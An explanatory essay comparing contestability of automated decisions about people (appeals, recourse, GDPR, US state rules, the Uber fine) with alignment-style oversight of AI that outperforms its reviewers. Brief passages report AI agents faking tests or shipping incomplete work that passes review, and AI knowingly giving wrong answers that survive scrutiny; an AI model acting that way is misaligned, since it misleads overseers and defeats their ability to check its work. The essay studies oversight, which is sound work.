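# Contesting automated decisions and supervising AI that outperforms its overseers: two meanings of human oversight compared

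## What oversight means in the two fields

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight of an automated system as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what the system does. This definition covers two research fields that mostly study different things. Work on fairness and accountability concerns decisions that institutions make about people with the help of software, such as who gets a loan, a visa or a benefit payment. Oversight there means that a person checks the machine's decision and the individual affected can appeal. Work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, concerns systems whose output people may be unable to judge. In this field, oversight means finding a way to tell good output from bad, often so that developers can use those judgments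 to train the system.

### Two reviewers

Two imagined cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a benefits agency runs software that compares claimants' declarations with payroll and bank records and gives each claim a fraud score. It flags a claimant who receives housing support because a former employer paid them a sum they did not declare. A benefits officer has the score, a line or two of explanation, the case file and perhaps ten minutes to review the flag. If the officer confirms it, the agency stops the payments and asks for money back. But the sum is back pay for work that ended before the claim began, and the scheme's rules do not count it as income. The claimant knows this, but nobody has asked them.

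In the other case, an engineer at a software company has to approve a change written by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. The agent programs better than the engineer does. It has rewritten the part of the product that handles customer accounts, several thousand lines across dozens of files, and all the automated tests pass. But the tests don't cover a bug in the new code that loses an update when two processes write to the same account at the same moment. Engineers at the companies that build AI now face much the same situation every day. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

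The officer works for the agency, but the review exists at least partly to protect the claimant. The claimant is the decision subject, the person whom an automated or machine-assisted decision concerns. The engineer's review protects the company and the people who use its product, and the change doesn't concern any of them in particular. If the company builds AI and uses the code in training its next model, more people have a stake. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a flaw that reaches a trained model is costly to fix because the developer has to retrain, and it may escape detection.

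Both reviewers can make two kinds of error. An officer can confirm a wrong flag, which takes money from someone entitled to it, or dismiss a correct one, which lets a fraud continue at public expense. An engineer who approves a faulty change ships the fault, and one who rejects a sound change wastes good work. Some of these errors take longer to discover than others. A claimant whose payments stop will notice within weeks, but a lost account update could go unnoticed for months and might still be hard to trace to the change.

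The machine's errors can also have different sources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, from misalignment, in which it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. (The paper uses "know" very loosely, so that a learned instinct counts.) Its example of misalignment is an AI system that confidently gives answers it knows are incorrect, but which survive scrutiny by human overseers. The fraud score's errors can only be mistakes in this sense, but the engineer cannot be sure that the agent's are. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete implementations and faked tests among the faults that researchers are likely to miss if they do not read what an agent has produced. Such faults pass a quick review because the tests look fine.

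### In, on and over the loop

Both cases start with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as people keeping decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The agency's software, for example, would suspend payments automatically, and the officer would monitor the queue with the power to halt it. A human over the loop reviews the system's aggregate performance rather than single decisions, as a manager might who reads the monthly error rates and decides whether the agency should keep the software. The terms "on the loop" and "over the loop" are less settled than "in the loop".

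Even the phrase "in the loop" has more than one origin. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person gives feedback that developers use for training. The benefits officer mainly authorises actions. The engineer may do all three jobs with one click, since an approval can also become a training example for the agent's next version.

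In software, human reviewers are becoming less involved. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work. On the scale it used, leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues remark that a person can do all of that without understanding the outputs. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, who described a further stage at which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people monitor by exception. He said Anthropic was one step short of that stage and moving towards it.

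### Contestability and recourse

The claimant has had no part in the review so far. A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs and have them reconsidered and corrected. If the claimant challenges the flag by sending in a payslip that dates the back pay, the agency should withdraw the flag because it was wrong from the start. Recourse is the ability of the person affected by a decision to get a better outcome by changing things within their power. A different claimant, whose savings really are above the scheme's limit, has recourse if spending some of them and applying again would bring the payments back.

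Recourse means showing people how to change a decision that is assumed to be correct, whereas contestability means letting them dispute the decision itself. An agency can offer one without the other. A letter explaining how far a claimant's savings must fall before they can reapply gives recourse, but it doesn't help someone whose file contains another person's bank balance. In some jurisdictions, people subject to automated decisions have a legal right to contest them. Users in the engineer's case have no close equivalent. They can report a bug once it has hurt them, but the company does not notify them of the change, and they have no standing to dispute it.

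### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The alignment field's term is scalable oversight, and its meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of practical problems about accidents in machine learning, made it a standard research problem. The paper considered cases where a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but evaluating it takes too many resources to do often.

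"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside a stray phone. The robot could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't keep asking all day. The designer cares about how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Because that inspection takes too long to repeat throughout training, training relies on something like a check for visible dirt on the floor. The robot could pass that check without meeting the designer's objective, for instance by hiding the mess under the rug.

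Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for ways to get more out of a "limited oversight budget". Their main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward after each attempt. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of attempts, though the designer still scores it on all of them, so it has to learn which easily observed signals predict the reward and when they stop predicting it. The system might receive those rewards at random or request them where it would learn the most. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task and seeing whether the system learned nearly as fast as with full feedback. They also suggested giving the system aggregate information about its decisions, and building hierarchies in which a top-level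 agent learns from rare rewards and sets more frequent ones for the agents below it. In all these proposals, they assumed that a slow, careful evaluation is right when it comes, as when someone spends three hours inspecting an office and can tell whether it is clean.

Later papers gradually dropped that assumption. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) kept the budget problem for ordinary systems but treated oversight of artificial general intelligence as a safety problem, on the grounds that people will at some point be unable to tell whether the system is serving or deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) made the ability gap part of the definition, describing scalable oversight as supervising AI that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, still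 included both senses, listing the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate sources of the problem. By 2026, papers often present the ability gap alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, asks how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) even credits the ability-gap version to the 2016 paper, which had posed the budget problem.

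The two senses call for different responses. An organisation can meet a shortage of feedback by hiring more reviewers or improving how it selects cases for them, but neither helps if no reviewer can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes errors from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and people's poor judgement of hard examples, even with perfect information and extended time, as fundamental.

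A rough way to sort cases is to ask whether the reviewer would get the answer right with unlimited time. The benefits officer would, given a free afternoon and a phone call to the claimant, so the officer's problem is a shortage. The engineer would do better with a free month, but might still miss the lost update because the agent used a technique the engineer had never seen. The distinction is less clear in practice. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers could verify, but only over a very long time. That shortage is so severe that it has the same effect as a gap in ability. Their other example, a human trying to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo, is closer to a pure gap in ability.

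Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of code is the more urgent problem for AI research, because it threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of the code is too hard for an expert to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that output rose while human review comments per line fell. These trends fit their argument, though comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing.

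Some researchers now prefer the name "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" because "scalable" may also refer to spreading oversight across a large number of inputs, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity*. The term "scalable oversight" had roughly that meaning in 2016. Shah and colleagues set the target for amplified oversight as feedback as good as that of a human who understood all the reasons for the system's output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. No such human exists, so nobody can check directly whether a method reaches the target. Most methods use AI to help the reviewer, for example by having a second copy of the model point out flaws in the first one's work.

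### Automation bias, complacency and the irony of automation

Reviewers also fail in ways that have little to do with how capable the machine is. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, described these failures in cockpits and control rooms well before modern AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error, defined in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

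*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report describes an experiment of this design in which eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the monitor could fail but the gauges could not.

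On six of the 100 events, the monitor stayed silent. Students who had the monitor missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students working without one. On six other events the monitor gave a wrong directive, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though the correct readings were in front of them. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. The students put the monitor's reliability at about 82% when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. The group with the monitor still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.67 against 83.68, so an overall accuracy figure would hide this pattern. The participants were students in a simplified simulator, not pilots.

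Two measures help to distinguish such results. Over-reliance means following a machine when it is wrong in cases the person would have judged correctly alone. Measuring it requires a comparison with unaided people, which the omission figures include. The error-correction rate is the share of the machine's wrong answers on which the reviewer is right. It was at most about 35% for the wrong directives in this experiment.

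Complacency is a failure of monitoring, and it can exist without any error if the machine is right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which others had usually treated separately, and proposed a model that joins them through attention. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An officer who stops opening the files behind the flags because the phone keeps ringing is complacent. An officer who opens the file, sees the dates on the payslip and confirms the flag anyway shows automation bias and commits an error of commission. The engineer who never looks for clashing updates, because the agent's automated checks raised no warning about them, makes an error of omission. Bengio and colleagues define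 automation bias more loosely, as relying on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny, which would include complacency. The difference matters when designing a fix, because a lighter workload may help an officer who doesn't open the files but will do little for one who opens them and still defers to the flag.

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate an industrial process partly to get rid of the unreliable human operator, then leave that operator responsible for whatever the automation cannot handle. The more advanced the control system, Bainbridge observed, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. But operators who only monitor, like engineers who stop writing code, get little practice. Their skill and awareness of the process fade, so they are least prepared to take over when they are needed.

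| | Benefits officer and fraud flag | Engineer and AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An official who could settle the case given enough time and the right documents | A programmer less able than the agent whose work they check |
| Beneficiary | The claimant, and the public that pays for the scheme | The company and the users of its product |
| Typical error | Confirming a wrong flag despite evidence in the file | Approving a fault that no test or warning brought up |
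| Standard of correctness | The scheme's rules, applied to facts that the claimant often knows best | What the product's owners would endorse if they fully understood the change |
| Remedy | Appeal, restored payments and arrears | Reverting the change and repairing the damage, once someone has found it |

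## The case for a right to contest automated decisions

Suppose the benefits agency's software is right about 98% of the claims it flags as fraud. If it flags 50,000 claims a year, 1,000 of those flags are wrong, and one of them concerns the claimant whose back pay looked like undeclared income. The low error rate describes the flagged claims as a group, and this claimant still has no explanation and no payments. Defenders of a right to contest automated decisions hold that the agency owes the claimant reasons, a hearing before someone who can change the result, and a remedy if the decision was wrong, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the agency's officers would.

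### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, model the right on due process, the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. American proposals for regulating AI at the time mostly concerned checks on whole systems before their use, and Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well. They also pointed out that such a right may or may not include a substantive standard for the decision. If a law entitled the claimant to a hearing but set no such standard, the agency could hold the hearing and then reply that its software may use any criterion.

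American courts have dealt with cases much like the claimant's. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it ends someone's payments, because a person with no other income cannot wait for a later one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. It weighed the person's stake, the risk of error, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Under that test, a more accurate system may justify a lighter procedure, but not eliminating the procedure altogether.

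Other defenders appeal to the individual's dignity and autonomy. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe the ability to contest a significant decision, whether a human or an algorithm made it, as a way to uphold both. They analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but they broadly saw it as protection for individuals and expected it to work through the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Most submitters were academics or businesses, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the people hit hardest by algorithmic decisions were largely missing.

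Almada (2019) argues in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* that an appeal after the event is not enough to protect people's self-determination. Almada proposes "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of stakeholders helps develop a system and can spot risks before it makes any decisions. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Contestable Camera Cars*. They define contestable AI as AI that stays open to human intervention throughout its life and sets up a "procedural relationship" between decision subjects and the people who control the system. They also value disputes as a source of information for improving the system.

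How well appeals catch errors matters a good deal for how elaborate they should be, but much less for whether a claimant should have one. If a hearing matters only because it catches mistakes, an agency could defeat the case for hearings by showing that its appeals officers overturn right decisions as often as wrong ones. That finding would not defeat the argument from dignity, which is that people shouldn't have to live under decisions that nobody will justify to them. But the argument from dignity gives little guidance on how much procedure to provide, and the money for hearings could instead pay for cleaner payroll data, which would prevent some wrong flags altogether.

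### Tools for experts and appeals for decision subjects

Much of the design research on contestability concerns tools that let trained users question a model. Lyons and colleagues describe one such tool, by Hirsch and colleagues, that evaluates how well psychotherapists deliver therapy. Its designers recommend testing the model for accuracy, training its users, monitoring it for systemic faults, and making its output understandable through explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each result. A therapist who disagrees with an evaluation can see where it came from and record the disagreement. The therapist is both the expert user and the person being evaluated, so one interface can serve both roles.

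In the benefits agency, different people fill those roles. A better screen might show the officer which bank entry raised the fraud score and let them override the score, but the claimant would never see that screen. The claimant needs to be told that a decision has been made and what to dispute, and needs somewhere to send evidence such as a payslip. Alfrink and colleagues cite Sarra's argument that a human in the loop is not enough if the decision subject and the human controller cannot have a real exchange.

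The officer and the claimant also need different information. Knowing how the software calculated its score helps the officer, but the claimant needs to know which rule makes that score a ground for stopping payments, and whether the rule fits the facts. Henin and Le Métayer, whom Alfrink and colleagues also discuss, use "explanation" for a description of how a system works and "justification" for an argument that its result meets an outside standard. An agency could explain its fraud model fully and still have no justification for treating back pay as income.

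### From notice to remedy

Amsterdam's parking fines show how simple an appeal can be. Cars with cameras scan number plates, and software checks them against a national parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photos to see whether the software misread the plate or whether the driver was, for example, unloading. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes by scooter to check. An owner who receives a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that displays the photos, and a third-party service will object on their behalf for free. The process can be this simple partly because most possible disputes can be settled by looking at a photo.

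A benefits case can go wrong at more points. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, are unusually specific about each of them. The state has since revised and adopted the rules, so the draft is more useful as a design for an appeal than as a guide to current law.

The claimant first needs notice. Under the draft, an organisation has thirty days after an adverse decision to explain in plain language what it decided, what part the software played and how to ask for a review.

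The notice must also give the principal reasons. Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" is acceptable. Kerry Thornhill, commenting on a later draft in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, shows why naming a category of data may not be enough. An applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says that it recorded four months of relevant experience against a criterion of twelve, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. The benefits claimant needs to see the date, amount and source of the payment that caused the flag, because "undeclared income" would not identify it.

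A person who is given good reasons for a decision can choose a ground for challenging it. The record may be false, the agency may have misapplied its own rule to a true record, the software may have malfunctioned, or the rule may itself be unlawful or unfair. Colorado's draft matches the type of review to the complaint. In one example, a property company declines to renew a lease because its system predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant discovers that the data include past violations but omit the investigations that cleared them. Rerunning the software wouldn't help because the data would still be incomplete, so the reviewer has to weigh the tenant's evidence. If the data are all correct and the tenant has always paid on time, the reviewer should audit the software instead.

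The draft also gives an example of a more limited review, in which a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score is below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal. The review does not address any objection that the cut-off itself is unreasonable.

The claimant can send a payslip as evidence, but it's often hard to document a negative, such as that a debt isn't theirs. The draft therefore shifts the burden of proof. If the organisation got the data from another source and has no documents to support them, the person's own statement that the data are wrong is enough.

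The review needs someone with authority to change the result. The draft calls for a reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. The reviewer must understand the subject and be protected from retaliation and from pressure by senior management. They may not use automated decision-making technology in the review. This prevents the reviewer from deferring to a second machine, but it also excludes the kind of help that most scalable oversight methods rely on.

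The organisation has ten days to acknowledge the request and 45 days to complete the review. Where possible, it must suspend the adverse decision in the meantime. This suspension may matter more to the claimant than any other part of the process because, as the court reasoned in *Goldberg*, someone who lives on a benefit can lose their home while waiting to be proved right.

If the claimant wins, the agency should undo the harm by restoring the payments, paying the arrears and removing the fraud allegation from the file. Under the draft, the reviewer must give reasons that address the claimant's evidence, whichever way the decision goes.

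Correcting the system comes last, and it helps people who never appealed. If the software can't distinguish back pay from wages, it will flag everyone else who receives back pay. Colorado's draft requires organisations to record who reviewed each decision, what evidence the reviewer had and why they upheld or overrode it. With these records, an agency could search for claimants in the same position and reopen their cases without waiting for complaints.

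### Recourse in numbers

Recourse answers a different need, and researchers have given it a precise mathematical form. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest change to a person's features that would have produced a different output. Let x stand for the person's features, f(x) for the model's output and y′ for the output they want. The method searches for alternative features x′ that minimise

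λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises falling short of the desired output y′, and d penalises distance from the person's real features. The weight λ rises until the output is close enough to y′. The function d divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, which makes euros comparable with years, and then adds up the results.

The nearest change may be one that the person cannot make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search for an action a that solves

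minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here +1 means approval, cost(a; x) measures how hard the action is for this person, and A(x) contains only the actions open to them, which excludes becoming younger, for example.

A hypothetical lender gives 2 points for each €1,000 of annual income, subtracts 3 for each €1,000 of debt and adds 3 for each full year in the current job. It approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns €39,000, owes €11,000 and has been in the job for two years scores 78 − 33 + 6 = 51, nine points short. In this example, income typically varies by €10,000, debt by €4,000 and time in a job by three years. The applicant rates the effort of earning each extra €1,000 a year at 3, of repaying each €1,000 at 2 and of staying another year in the job at 4.

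| Change | New score | Distance | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €4,500 more a year | 60 | 0.45 | 13.5 |
| Repay €3,000 | 60 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Stay three more years | 60 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Repay €2,000 and stay one more year | 60 | 0.83 | 8 |

A pay rise is the smallest change by distance, but it takes this applicant the most effort. Repaying €3,000 takes the least effort. If they have only €2,000 in savings, that option is no longer in A(x), and the best plan is to repay what they can and wait a year. For some people, A(x) contains no action that reaches 60 points. Ustun and colleagues' method can prove this for linear models such as this one, so a lender could find out before using a model which applicants it would leave without recourse.

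Now suppose that €5,000 of the recorded debt belongs to a stranger with the same name. The applicant's true score is 78 − 18 + 6 = 66, and the lender should have approved the loan. If the applicant followed advice to repay €3,000, they would be spending their own money to offset somebody else's debt. They need an appeal that corrects the record without requiring them to change their own circumstances.

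An applicant may also have grounds for appeal when every figure is accurate. Suppose the applicant has worked for the same employer for five years, but the lender restarts the count when someone returns from parental leave, which they did two years ago. Counting all five years gives 78 − 33 + 15 = 60. The recourse would be to wait three years or repay part of the loan. On appeal, they could argue that the lender has no good reason to restart the count. A list of possible changes might help them notice the problem, and Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations to support challenges as well as to guide future behaviour. But the applicant would still need someone to hear their argument.

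### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or to which the person has consented. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that guidance suggests this means an internal review but doesn't specify how the organisation should conduct one.

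The EU's Court of Justice clarified what explanation people can demand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could require an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might. This brings the legal standard close to Wachter and colleagues' proposal. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

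The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people for credit, jobs or public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 86 entitles an affected person to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but not to have anyone reconsider the decision. An amendment has moved the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are classed as high-risk because of their use and not because they are part of a regulated product, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them, though systems intended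 for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Britain has loosened the European approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now fully automate significant decisions in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The European Commission has proposed a similar change. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the proposal would turn the EU's Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

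American states are moving the other way. On 30 September 2026, California's governor approved SB 947, a law on automated decisions at work that takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the output, and drop it if that person finds it inaccurate or can't corroborate it. The worker gets a written notice, the contact details of a person who can tell them more and, on request, a description of their own data, but has no right to a hearing. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

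From 1 January 2027, California privacy rules will cover large businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about credit, housing and work. With some exceptions, these businesses must let people either opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

Colorado's new statute starts on the same day and applies to organisations of any size. Its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists rights to correct false data and to request human review of an adverse decision. Organisations must provide that review only where "commercially reasonable", and people can correct facts but not scores or predictions. The act creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, the state's attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix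 any fixable violation before taking action.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Whether these laws apply depends heavily on what a human did in the decision process. An organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR entirely by involving a person in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide when that person's role is real.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) dates the decision to 17 August 2026. The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and low customer ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and says that its policies include human reviews.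 Because the authority found that no human took part at all, the case was relatively easy and doesn't show how much involvement would have been enough.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case brought by drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the evidence, but the court found that the company had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic. This fits the guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority adds that reviewers must use their power to change a decision when a case warrants it, PPC Land reports. California's privacy rules similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse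 it along with other relevant information and to be able to change the decision.

Organisations can also split a decision between them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it. The agency therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a loan officer at the end of the process if that officer usually follows the score.

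SB 947 requires less, because the human who corroborates a dismissal may use the same data that produced the software's output. If a faulty clock has recorded a warehouse worker as absent, a manager who checks the system's recommendation against the clock's records will find that the two agree.

Colorado puts the burden of proof on the organisation. The rules it adopted on 19 November presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker drew on other material, had time to weigh it and was free to reject the score. An October draft tied the presumption to whether the score was consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw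 (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this test confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the software's answer independently.

That description fits a recruiter who reads the whole application before agreeing with the score. But an outsider can't distinguish this recruiter from one who glanced at the score and clicked "reject". The employer should bear that uncertainty because only the employer, not the rejected applicant, can keep records of how it decides.

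The law mostly regulates the conditions of review rather than its results. None of these tests measures how often a reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. Authority, training, time and a full file make a proper review possible, but people can have the right information and still follow the machine, as many of Skitka's students did.

### Who is able to use the right

A common objection to contestability is that it gives the most work to the people least able to do it. A claimant who has just lost their income must understand a legal notice, find an old payslip and meet a deadline. Many claimants never contest the decision. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority which found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights among the barriers to going to court,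 and cite reports that American states have failed to tell people about a decision or how to appeal it. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West. Of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's moderation decision, many had found no instructions or received no reply.

People who do appeal and win may change nothing for anyone else. An agency can quietly repay the one claimant in fifty who complains and keep the faulty software. This may even save it money if repaying those few costs less than fixing the fault. The privacy group EPIC raised a related worry, telling Colorado's rulemakers that many of the draft provisions would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility.

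Moving the work of contesting a decision away from the individual would solve part of the problem. Suspending a decision during review protects people who need time to gather evidence, and requiring the agency to prove that its data is correct protects people who have no evidence. In enforcement cases, SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

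The other part is collective challenge, which the GDPR supports by letting people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. The Uber fine began with such a complaint, which the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme made to CNIL in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. Few of them could have investigated Uber's software alone. The Dutch authority reports that Uber has since stopped the practice, which also benefits drivers who never heard of the complaint. An individual appeal would have restored one driver's account and probably left the system running.

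But collective challenge is slow. Six years passed between the complaint and the fine, and the appeal will add to that. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced by May 2026 was annulled or under challenge. The fine also does not compensate the drivers for lost earnings. A driver who can't pay this month's rent still needs an individual appeal that works within days, although a fault that affects thousands also needs someone with the resources to prove a pattern.

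Representation is also difficult, because the people who speak for a group may not share its members' interests. Alfrink and colleagues showed a video of an imagined contestable camera car to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and interviewed them about it. Representation was among the main obstacles they identified, along with the city's limited capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly. Almada's proposal to involve affected people in design faces the same problem earlier, since the claimants with the most to lose may be the hardest to recruit.

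## The case for meaningful human control

Legal tests of human involvement depend on whether a reviewer had the time, information and authority to change a decision. The debate over autonomous weapons began with a different worry, that a machine might kill someone wrongly and nobody could fairly be held responsible. Campaigners and diplomats in that debate came to demand "meaningful human control". Philosophers have since developed the phrase into a theory that explains how a person can approve every decision without controlling any of them.

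### From weapons to a general theory

Once launched, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that such weapons could tell civilians from combatants, and some thought it wrong in principle to let any machine decide who dies. Many also feared a "responsibility gap", in which neither the commander nor the programmer had enough control over an attack to deserve blame for it. Article 36, a British campaign group, responded with the principle that humans must remain in control of, and morally responsible for, the relevant decisions about lethal force.

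The principle of meaningful human control became popular before anyone had worked out what it required. Some scholars wanted a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Roorda thought commanders could keep control without an operator at that stage if they followed NATO's existing targeting procedures. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define control before asking who should exercise it.

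Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A process can fail to respond to reasons, as when severe agoraphobia stops someone from going outside to help a stranger even though they see a good reason to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond one person's mind to include the machines and organisations through which people act. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

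### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To define "responds", the paper borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would have believed if the facts had been different. Suppose a military officer relies on a surveillance system to find out whether children are present at a target, and let P stand for "children are present". The system tracks P if both of these hold:

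- If P were true, the system would report P.
- If P were false, the system would not report P.

The plan of attack must also change when the report gives the officer a reason to change it. Since no system is perfectly reliable, someone has to set a minimum for how often the plan changes when it should.

A system can have an excellent record and still fail the condition. The paper describes an image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow. It gave good results but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

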